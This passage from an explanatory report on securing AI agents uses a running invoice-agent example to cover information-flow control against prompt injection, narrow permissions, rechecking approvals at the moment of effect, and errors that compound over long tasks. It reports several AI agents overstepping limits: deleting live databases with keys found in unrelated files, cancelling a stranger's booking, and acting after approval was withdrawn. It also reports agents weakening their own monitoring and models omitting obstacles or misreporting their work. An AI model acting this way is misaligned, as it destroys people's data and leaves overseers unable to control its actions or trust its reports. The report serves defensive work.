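The supplier then asks whether its price is competitive, and the agent looks up what the rival charges. The label is now {finance, packaging supplier} ∩ {finance, rival} = {finance}. The packaging supplier is no longer a permitted reader, so the code blocks the reply. It would do so even if the agent had written only that others are a little cheaper, because the label depends on what the agent read, not on how it worded the answer. Separate checks on reading prices and answering emails would have missed this combination.

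The trust part of the label protects actions such as payments. Under the stricter of FIDES's policies, the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. On its own, this rule would stop the invoice agent from paying any bill, since every bill arrives in an outsider's email. FIDES therefore stores the email where the main model cannot see it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an answer of a fixed type, such as a yes or no on whether it contains a bill, which leaves very little room for an injected instruction.

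CaMeL, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted data away from the planning model. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan cannot depend on anything the tools return. This is safer, but it rules out tasks where the agent must read something before choosing its next step.

Zhou and Zhang warn that even a one-word answer can expose confidential data, such as a "yes" when the question is whether the company has approved a draft for release. A fixed format limits what an answer can contain, but someone still has to decide whose answer to accept.

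The guarantee also depends on someone labelling the data correctly. It covers data that the agent copies or rewrites, but not what outsiders infer from its behaviour. If the agent asks for a discount only when a rival is cheaper, the seller can infer from the request that a rival may be cheaper. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads confidential data.

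### What the tests found

With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the hiding but without the final check, 21 attacks succeeded. But FIDES completed only 52.5% of tasks in banking, the area closest to the invoice agent's job, against 98.8% for an unprotected agent with the same model. Many of the failures were deliberate refusals, because the task was to read a file and do what it said. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion for systems such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

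They also argue that this comparison is unfair because companies rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without asking. The real alternative is an agent that keeps interrupting people. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and shows the labels to the planning model so that the model can avoid refusals. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

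Three systems from the second half of 2026 show how much the drawbacks of protection depend on the design and on the test. *SPA* (2026) plans first and refuses to pass untrusted tool results into more trusted tools. APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, can start a temporary copy of the agent to read untrusted material. The copy returns only values in a fixed format, so the main agent's label can stay unchanged. FlowSeal, by Shim and colleagues, intercepts every attempt to write or share, and a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records.

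| System | Test | Attacks or leaks that succeeded | Tasks completed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo, banking only | 0 | 52.5% | 98.8% unprotected |
| *SPA* | AgentDojo | 0 of 949 runs | 29.0% | 53.0% without flow control |
| APPA (Kravchenko and colleagues) | Simulated company work | 0 of 600 runs | 88–90% | 90–92.5% with permissive settings |
| FlowSeal (Shim and colleagues) | Privacy tests | 0–3.3% of protected items | 72.4% | 75.9% for the best alternative defence |

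In SPA's results, flow control stopped the last four successful attacks out of 949 but reduced the share of work completed by 24 percentage points. The security gain looks small for that much lost work because the model already resisted nearly all of these familiar attacks. Flow control should help more against attacks the model doesn't resist.

APPA's figures are the most encouraging, but they need some care. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose corresponding author is at the software company Archestra, designed the company test to exercise the kind of recovery that APPA offers. On AgentThreatBench, a test suite they did not design, APPA still blocked every attack but completed 64.2–76.7% of tasks. The recovery features clearly matter, since completion of the company tasks with one model fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies. In the same experiments, attacks on the company tasks succeeded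 against two versions of FIDES in 26–35% of runs, mainly because flow control enforces only the written policy, and theirs did not express the rules that the test checked, such as exact recipients.

A defence that stops every attack on one test may still fail on another, or leave the agent unable to complete most of its tasks. In *The Same Zero*, an agent protected only by stronger written instructions let no attacks through on the researchers' own test, but failed in 1.9% of runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It had passed the first test because the model refused the attacks, and those refusals did not carry over to new cases. Another defence, which removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need, let no attacks through on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, down from 86.6%.

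Much of the lost work occurs because labels become stricter as data accumulate, and nothing relaxes them automatically. Once the invoice agent has read the rival's price, everything it writes in that session is for finance only, including a plain confirmation that a bill arrived. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in networks of agents. Keeping the sensitive tools together in a few agents reduced it. So did using more agents, although the number of connections to monitor then grew by up to the square of the number of agents. No layout eliminated label creep. The simulation used no real models, but it follows from how labels combine that someone must have the power to approve a particular release.

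### Simpler measures

A company can do a good deal without labels, mostly by keeping data away from the agent. The ledger search could return the account number, the agreed price and the open order, but leave out the clerk's notes. The agent then cannot leak the remark about the hospital, with or without an attacker. AirGapAgent, a research system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly limits the private data available to a conversation. The drawback is that the agent loses useful information in the note. If the company wants to pay this supplier early, someone has to enter an earlier payment date in a field that the agent can see.

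Masking hides part or all of a value. To check a bill, for example, the agent only needs to know whether the account number matches the ledger, and ordinary code can compare the two and return yes or no. Masking works well for account and card numbers because they have a fixed format, but agents already protect these numbers best. It helps much less with remarks in ordinary sentences, which are harder to find automatically and which agents reveal more readily.

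The company could also use separate agents for separate data. One would compare prices across suppliers and report to the finance manager, and another would answer emails with access to one supplier's records at a time. The simulation by Gregory and colleagues supports this arrangement, but it works only if the agents share very little information. If the pricing agent sends the email agent a summary that includes a rival supplier's price, the email agent could reveal that price in a reply.

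Memory needs tight limits because it carries data from one supplier's task into the next. The company might let the agent save only specific facts, such as a supplier's billing currency, and might store them separately for each supplier and delete them after a year. Logs can record which records the agent opened and which emails it sent without copying their contents, which also leaves fewer copies of personal details subject to data protection law. An investigator would then need permission to open the originals. With so little memory, the agent will sometimes ask a supplier for a document it already requested months earlier.

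## How should an agent's power to change systems be limited?

Even if the invoice agent can't see rivals' prices, it can still pay the wrong account. To decide what an agent may change, a company has to know how much each change could affect and whether anyone can undo it. IMDA lists both as factors in how risky an agent's actions are. The invoice agent's possible operations rank roughly as follows, from safest to most dangerous.

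| Operation | What it affects | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | No records change | There is nothing to undo, unless the data leak |
| Draft a payment | One entry in the company's own payment list | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Edit a record, such as an agreed price | Every later bill that the agent checks against it | Yes, if the ledger keeps the old value |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | The entry, yes; payments already sent, often not |
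| Send a payment | The company's money | Only if the recipient or a bank returns it |
| Delete the ledger | Every supplier, and everyone who uses the ledger | Only from a backup |

The order can change with the amounts, since a €20 payment to the wrong supplier matters less than a wrong price for something the company buys every week.

### Changes that are reversible only on paper

Suppose a forged email leads the agent to replace the packaging supplier's account number on 3 March. The supplier complains on 24 March, and the clerk restores the old number in a few seconds. By then the company has sent the fraudster three weekly payments of €1,840, or €5,520 in total. Restoring the number doesn't recover that money, and the company still owes it to the supplier.

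A change is fully reversible only until someone acts on it, and a company can lengthen that period by delaying when changes take effect. For example, if a payment system held every new supplier account number for three days, a clerk could phone the supplier and cancel a forged change before any money was sent.

### The waiting list and two deleted databases

Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that an AI agent whose user was fourth on a gym waiting list cancelled the booking of a stranger in first place as a test, which moved the user up to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the case on 11 August, pointing out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

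The booking software let the agent cancel a reservation that belonged to someone else. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's report that there were no authorisation checks on such cancellations. Checking that the reservation belonged to the account making the request would have prevented the harm, as would a tool on the user's side that could only book and cancel in his name. The evidence for the incident is largely the user's own description, and Information Age notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical.

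Two cases in which coding agents deleted live databases are better confirmed, because the companies that supplied the tools or hosting responded publicly. In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the company had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make any changes.

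The agent could do this because it had write access to a database shared by the app's test and live versions. Separate databases would have confined the deletion to test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's behaviour unacceptable and within days announced automatic separation of test and live databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

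*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a separate test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, using an access token (a key that software uses to log in) that it had found in an unrelated file. That single request deleted the database in nine seconds. Crane, who founded the company and wrote the account, had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data.

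Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, gives the same main facts. The token covered everything in the customer's account. Deleting a volume through the programming interface took effect immediately, whereas a customer who deleted the same volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. This difference had already affected another customer on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee explains that the 48-hour window did not apply to deletions made through the programming interface.

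Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every token had full power, while Abdelwahab lists types limited to one workspace or one project and concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. But these types mainly limit where a token works, so a token meant for managing the live project's domains might still have been able to delete its data. Crane's demand for tokens that also limit which operations are allowed is therefore reasonable.

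Railway recovered the data after Crane published his post, but too late to prevent a Saturday of disruption for his customers. People arrived to collect cars, and the customers had no record of their bookings. Crane helped them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### Why broad write access is the underlying fault

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has write access across the file system on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of what passed through the firewall. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion.

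The agent had little reason to suspect the request, because tidying up logs is an ordinary maintenance job and nothing in the wording is obviously malicious. A filter for suspicious requests would have to catch every new phrasing. The organisation could instead have withheld permission to delete firewall logs, which an agent that installs patches doesn't need. The second half of the request would then have failed however the insider phrased it.

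An invoice agent with write access to the whole ledger is vulnerable because anyone who can send it a message could ask it to pay a bill and delete old entries.

### Fewer and narrower ways to write

The finance manager can start the agent with no write access and add permission for one kind of change at a time. She might first let it add notes to invoices and then draft payments. The clerk can keep handling changes to bank details, because suppliers seldom change banks and a mistake there is expensive.

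Before a new version of the agent handles real bills, the company can test it on a copy of the ledger with invented suppliers and a payment form that isn't connected to a bank. Replit now gives each app two databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can change the test database but can see live data only through a read-only copy. But a separate test system gives little protection if the agent can find a working key to the live one, as the PocketOS case shows.

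The tools can also be narrower. A general tool that runs any database command could look up one price or delete every supplier. A tool for drafting payments might accept only an invoice number and an amount, while ordinary code takes the account number from the ledger. An attacker could still forge an email asking the agent to pay a different account, but the agent would have nowhere to enter the number.

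Narrow tools take work to build, and an agent limited to them gets stuck on cases nobody planned for, such as a refund spread over two invoices. They suit an invoice agent better than a coding agent, which needs to run many kinds of command to be useful. An agent can also misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he writes that Railway's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. By his own account, the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's existing protections by calling an older interface directly.

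### Caps and previews

If the company later lets the agent send payments, a limit of €5,000 per payment won't limit the total. An agent stuck in a loop that sent €5,000 every second would pay out €3 million in ten minutes. The agent could also get around the limit by paying a €12,000 bill in three parts. The payment system therefore needs a daily cap and a rule of one payment per invoice.

Suppose the 2,000 monthly invoices average €1,500. The company then pays about €143,000 on each of 21 working days, so a daily cap of €200,000 would rarely block legitimate payments. The company could still lose up to €200,000 in a day, but not the full month's €3 million.

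Limits on how fast an agent can act are useful even where no money is involved. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have reduced that to about 17 files, although it would also slow down a legitimate clean-up. The cyber agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt attacks.

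A preview shows the effect of a change before it happens. When a user publishes an app on Replit, the platform flags database changes that could remove data and can first apply them to a temporary copy of the live system. The live database changes only after the user approves. Before the invoice agent changes a supplier's account number, a preview might show the old and new numbers side by side, with the four payments due to that supplier this week.

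Ordinary code should generate the preview that users approve, using the request that will run, because the agent's own description of it may be wrong. The preview must also show the whole request. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, lists security flaws, since fixed, in which users approved a command and the product ran it with extra arguments that the screen hadn't shown. Even a complete preview helps only if someone reads it carefully.

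### Backups, logs and the agent's own permissions

A backup offers little protection if an agent can delete it with the same key as the original. Crane complained that Railway stored customers' backups in the same volume as their data, so one request removed both. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and Replit keeps live databases for seven days after deletion.

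Such a delay may protect against only one kind of data loss. In another thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run a command that deletes tables inside a database asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. Someone replied that the two situations were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for such deletions.

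The company should also practise restoring its ledger before it needs to. After the SaaStr deletion, the agent claimed that recovery was impossible, and the company nearly believed it, but the rollback worked.

The company can't undo a payment by restoring a backup, but it can delay the payment. If the bank releases the agent's payments in one batch at four o'clock, the clerk has until then to cancel any of them.

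All of these limits fail if the agent can change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, deny them write access to logs, and require a person to review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work.

An agent can have the power to change a system without anyone intending it. If a €5,000 payment cap is stored in a settings file in the folder where the agent saves its drafts, an agent that can write to the folder can also raise the cap. The payment system should hold the cap itself, and the ledger should keep its own record of changes.

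### Rechecking at the moment of effect

At 10:00, a finance manager approves a payment of €4,200. The agent prepares it, then works on other bills. At 10:20, she learns that the goods arrived broken and withdraws her approval. But the original approval is still in the agent's context window, and the payment form checks only the amount and the account, so the payment still goes through at 10:40.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published flaws in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, where an approval did not cover what the product did. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concern OpenClaw, so the list is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

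Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, puts the decisive check in the system that makes the change permanent. For the €4,200 payment, that system would need to establish five things as the money leaves:

1. The approval is still in force and covers this exact payment.
2. The facts it relied on still hold, such as the supplier's account number.
3. Any step that had to come first is complete, such as confirming the delivery.
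4. The request matches the approved one in its target, operation and contents.
5. Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task that the payment belongs to.

A single justification has to meet all the conditions that apply. If C is the set of justifications offered for a change and x is the state of affairs at that moment, including the exact change requested, the rule is:

allowed(x, C) ⇔ there is a J in C such that valid(x, J)

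This rules out combining parts of different approvals. Suppose the manager approves the payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. Someone then edits the account number, which makes it version 8. The manager's deputy approves the same payment against version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A system that checked separately for an approval in force and an approval of version 8 would find the manager's for the first and the deputy's for the second. It would then pay the new account, even though no approval still in force covers it.

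The system must also check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step, or someone could withdraw the approval in between. This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments. The approval service then issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact payment, and the payment service uses up the reservation as it pays. If someone withdraws the approval before the reservation expires, the payment may still go through. The experiments used reservations lasting from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds.

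Santos-Grueiro tested how agents behave without such a check by giving five models 18 tasks that involved lasting changes, such as updating a ticket. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, in two different ways for each task. The table shows how often the agent completed the task anyway.

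| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the runs. The first column is a little unfair to the models, since they could not have discovered the change in many of those runs. But in 14 of the 36 cases their ordinary reading tools would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of these and Sonnet in 9. The stronger models almost always respected a notice. When the models had a status tool, the results depended on whether they used it. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12.

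Ordinary measures of success can miss changes that an agent makes after losing permission. On three customer service tasks from the standard test τ-bench, when permission was withdrawn just before a change, four of the models tested made the change anyway in every unprotected run. The test's scoring still gave them full marks because it checked only whether the database ended up as expected.

With the check in place, no unauthorised change went through in the 18 tasks, but this follows from the design, because the check and the scoring applied the same rule. The trials with existing software are more informative. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, pauses for a person's approval and then acts without rechecking whether anything has changed. In one set of trials, it applied all 28 writes that were no longer authorised. Adding the check blocked all 28. In a related trial, the check let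 through all 62 writes that had a current, exact approval.

The coding trials also tested what agents do after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and then tried to release the fixes to a live system after someone had withdrawn permission. All 12 releases went out when the system did not check for permission, and none did when it checked. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agents instead released to a test system, which they had separate approval to use and which their instructions named as the fallback.

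The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. But it cannot stop changes that bypass it or narrow overly broad permissions. The PocketOS token was valid when the agent used it and covered the deletion, so a fresh check would have passed.

Someone also has to choose which facts each approval depends on. When 16 processes tried to update the same record at once, only one in 16 attempts succeeded, because the first update created a new version and the other approvals no longer matched. If each of the wholesaler's approvals depended on the supplier's entire record, and each payment updated the balance in it, four of five payments approved together would fail. If the finance manager tied approvals to the account number alone, all five would go through, but so would a payment approved before someone marked the supplier as disputed.

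## How do mistakes build up over a long task?

A payment can match a current approval exactly and still be wrong because the agent misread a figure forty steps earlier. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make such a mistake and more later steps that the mistake can affect.

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to reconcile a year's account with the packaging supplier. The agent works through 100 bills, credits and payments in order and carries the balance forward each time, so one misread entry makes every later balance wrong. If it handles each entry correctly with probability p, and a mistake on one entry doesn't change the odds on the next, its chance of getting through n entries without a mistake is:

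P(no mistakes) = pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per entry, the agent gets all 100 entries right about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. In this example, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 entries without a mistake at 99% accuracy, and 693 entries at 99.9%.

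The company can get the same gain without a better model. If a check catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, an agent with 99% accuracy leaves one entry in 1,000 wrong, the same as an unchecked agent with 99.9% accuracy.

| Check on an agent that is 99% accurate | Flawless over 10 entries | Over 100 | Over 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Repairs half of the mistakes | 95% | 61% | 8% |
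| Repairs nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 61% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with length measured by how long a person would need. Payments require a higher success rate. If mistakes compound at a constant rate, the formula implies that an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about seven minutes.

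### Where the simple model goes wrong

OpenAI reports that its research agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. At a constant error rate, they should finish about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46²), but they finished 35%. The comparison is rough because the longer tasks may differ in ways other than length.

One possible reason is that mistakes cluster. Suppose nine supplier accounts in ten are tidy and the agent makes no mistakes on them, while the scans in the tenth are so poor that it gets 10% of the entries wrong. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of accounts without a mistake instead of 37%. Each messy account contains about ten errors, but these are easier for the company to handle because it can learn to recognise poor scans and give them to the clerk.

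Some evidence suggests that failures also cluster within a single run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes some studies in which failures cluster at one stage of a run, and others in which coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail. A monitor might use such signs to pause an agent early, though they may not appear in other tasks, such as bookkeeping.

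Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. If each of the 1,000 sub-agents that built Claude Fable 5.2's operating system had taken only ten steps, at 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of no mistakes would have been about 1 in 22,000. The agents must have repaired or worked around many mistakes. This is easier in software, because an agent can see that something is wrong when a program won't start, whereas a ledger with a wrong balance can still be used.

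An early mistake that an agent doesn't correct can affect the rest of the task. If the invoice agent assumes at the third entry that the supplier has already deducted its credits, it may treat all the later credits wrongly while doing each sum correctly. Under the formula, this one wrong decision would count as 98 failures.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used several AI models to sort every mistake in every failed run into 88 predefined categories and to separate new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones. Faulty assumptions about the set-up, such as expecting a tool that isn't there, mostly occurred near the start of a run. The paper concludes that the real danger of long tasks is that agents rarely catch and undo the first mistake, not that they make more mistakes. Since the classification covers only failed runs, it probably makes agents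 look worse at recovering than they are.

### Experiments on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether models can carry out a long task when they are given the plan and all the knowledge they need. Larger models kept going for many more turns, even where small models were nearly perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the runs went on, partly because the text got longer and partly because models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context window. The paper calls this second effect self-conditioning.

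Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it adds mistakes to runs that already have one but doesn't change the chance of a flawless run. If the invoice agent's error rate rose from 1% to 3% (an invented figure) after its first mistake, it would average 1.7 mistakes over 100 entries instead of 1.

Making the models larger did not reduce self-conditioning, but letting them reason before answering did. OpenAI has no plans to offer GPT-6 Astra without reasoning, so the effect is probably weaker in today's agents than in 2025.

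*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes two more results from 2025. Web agents that completed 40–50% of tasks in short sessions completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history of interactions, even though the relevant information was still in the context window. Software agents got worse at an accelerating rate as their conversations grew. They reread files, repeated failed tool calls, and wrote redundant summaries that left less room in the context for useful material.

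OpenAI's more recent figures show that those percentages are out of date, but agents still struggle to recover from mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites 2026 work on a "no-recovery bottleneck": once an agent has settled on a wrong intermediate result deep into a task, most current designs have little ability to detect it and go back.

Failures make a task longer, which makes the effect of length easy to exaggerate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A plot of success against the number of steps will then show long runs failing more, partly because failures made those runs long. The web experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the history around it.

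There is also no general number of steps after which agents become unreliable. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) warns that behaviour on long tasks depends heavily on the field, and that researchers define length inconsistently. A company whose agent handles supplier accounts therefore has to measure the agent's reliability on those accounts, rather than rely on a safe task length from coding.

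### Gaps that nobody reports

Suppose the delivery notes for March are missing from the folder. The agent reconciles the account from the bills alone and reports that the balance agrees. That may be true, but nobody has confirmed that the goods arrived in March. The finance manager then closes the books, and next year's budget relies on them. If someone later questions a delivery, they have to trace back through several documents to discover that the notes were missing.

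OpenAI's newest models have become more prone to this kind of omission, which the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a section on "blocker deception". GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The omissions rose in two tests, according to Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*. In one example, the file the model was supposed to edit was missing. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, have reduced the problem.

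GPT-6 Astra was more honest about its work than GPT-5.6 Sol in two OpenAI tests. In the first, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In the second, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading accounts of coding work four times as often, for example by reporting checks it had not made. OpenAI had picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so neither test gives a rate for everyday work. The next model, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, was not honest with testers about which actions it had taken, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

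Because results move back and forth like this, a company shouldn't assume that the next model will report its gaps. The company can use ordinary code to count the entries in the account and require the agent to mark each one as matched, unmatched or missing a document. If 100 entries went in and the agent accounts for 91, the code rejects the report. The agent could still mark an unmatched entry as matched, but that would be a specific false statement that someone can check against the delivery notes.

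### Mistakes that pass between agents

When one agent passes a result to another, it usually leaves out how uncertain the result is. Suppose the sub-agent that reads the ninety-page supply contract can't read the price clearly, and reports €0.46 a box when the contract price is €0.40. The invoice agent approves bills at €0.46, and a third agent uses the figure to compare suppliers. A person who sees all three agree may take that as confirmation, although the figure comes from a single blurred page.

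The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a worse scenario, in which a small flaw causes a group of agents to keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the extra tool calls strain the system. Some calls fail, agents make up results, and downstream agents accept those results as true. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often errors spread this way.

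Agents can also produce a bad outcome when each has done its own job properly. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The first agent can then promise a customer a refund that the second one blocks. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the conflict, so the company has to test them together.

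To stop errors from spreading, a company can require agents to cite a source for every figure. The contract reader would then send "€0.46, page 41, poor scan", and ordinary code could reject a price marked as uncertain. For an important price, the receiving agent could open page 41 itself. But it would then need access to part of the contract, which the separate contract reader was partly meant to prevent. A company might reasonably accept this for one page but not for the whole contract.

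### How long a mistake goes unnoticed

Suppose the wholesaler buys a competitor and asks the agent to enter the competitor's old invoices, 200 an hour, day and night. If 0.5% of the entries are wrong, the agent makes one wrong entry an hour on average. The number that builds up is:

wrong entries = entries per hour × share wrong × hours until someone notices and stops the agent

If someone notices after a day, there are 24 wrong entries. After an hour, there is one.

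| Arrangement | Entries per hour | Share wrong | Time until noticed | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 200 | 0.5% | 24 hours | 24 |
| More accurate agent | 200 | 0.05% | 24 hours | 2.4 |
| Volume limit | 20 | 0.5% | 24 hours | 2.4 |
| Faster detection | 200 | 0.5% | 1 hour | 1 |

Detection time and the volume of work matter as much as accuracy here, and the company has more control over them. It can limit the agent's volume immediately, whereas it has no way to make the model ten times more accurate. But with that limit, the old invoices would take ten times as long to enter. Faster detection avoids this delay, so it is usually the better place to spend money.

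Small spot checks will usually miss the mistakes at this error rate. A clerk who looks at 20 random entries has about a 10% chance of seeing a wrong one. For a 95% chance, she would have to check about 600, which is three hours of the agent's output. The company needs software that checks every entry, for example by comparing the amount entered with the amount on the original bill.

Slow audits can be good enough where mistakes are easy to undo. IMDA describes Dayos, a company whose agent handles routine IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these requests every two weeks, and Dayos accepts the delay because all of the agent's actions on them can be reversed. If the invoice agent's entries were audited only every two weeks, about 336 wrong entries would build up between audits, and the company might already have paid some of those bills.

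A mistake that repeats is easier to find. If the agent has saved the wrong currency for one supplier, every invoice from that supplier is wrong, and the clerk will find the mistake by checking any one of them. Checking at least one invoice per supplier therefore makes more sense than picking at random from all the invoices.

### Checking the work along the way

A checkpoint is a point in a task where the system verifies and saves the work so far, so that the agent can return there if something goes wrong later. In the earlier example, the agent prepares a 100-entry account with 99% accuracy on each entry. If the company runs a perfect check only at the end and starts over after any mistake, the agent will process about 273 entries on average before it produces a correct account. With a checkpoint every ten entries, it repeats only the faulty group and processes about 111.

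This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent failed because of a bad scan, it may fail the same way every time, so the system should pass the entry to the clerk after two or three tries.

Checkpoints matter most just before a change that other people will see. In the running example of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent takes 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them change anything outside its own work. It renames an account and sends a message to the wrong person. Checking each of these two actions first would have taken little effort and could have prevented all the outside harm.

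The check must use the source data, not the agent's summary. If the agent misreads €1,840 as €1,480 and writes the wrong figure in its notes, a checker that reads only the notes will not find the mistake. Ordinary code can compare the ledger with the bank statement and the supplier's statement of account. But it will miss mistakes that those documents share, such as a bill for boxes that never arrived.

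Some checks need judgement, such as deciding whether a supplier's explanation for a higher price is acceptable, and companies increasingly use a second model for these. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge each step of another agent's run. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' ability to find the first mistake fell more than their ability to judge steps overall. They missed small factual errors in long texts and sometimes marked correct steps as wrong by applying rules that did not exist. One Gemini model stayed relatively stable on long runs with reasoning but got much worse without it.

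A model checker should therefore review short stretches of work, which is another reason for frequent checkpoints. False alarms also add up. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of correct entries will interrupt a 100-entry account about twice, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

### When to stop, and where to restart

A step budget ends a run after a fixed number of tool calls. If an account normally takes twenty operations, a budget of forty leaves room for some trouble. A spending budget limits money in the same way, including the cost of running the model. The company can also stop an agent that has made the same failed call three times, which would catch the loops seen in long coding sessions much sooner than a total limit. Budgets suit repetitive work best, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps open-ended work, like building an operating system, normally takes.

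An agent should also stop when it is uncertain, but it may not always admit that it is. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation and had a monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged minor problems in 13.6% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra, down from 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Typical examples are overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success.

The company can set rules that pause the agent however confident it is. The agent might be paused when a bill has no order number, when the balance differs from the supplier's statement, or when an amount is ten times that supplier's average. Each pause takes some of the clerk's time, and if there are too many, she will stop checking them carefully.

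After a stop, the company can restore the ledger to the last checkpoint if it has kept a usable backup. But the agent's context window still holds the wrong balance and the reasoning that led to it, and self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely. The system should therefore open a new context with the verified balance and the original documents, and delete anything the agent saved to memory since the checkpoint. Restoring the ledger doesn't undo emails and payments that have already gone out, so the clerk should get a list of them before the agent starts again.

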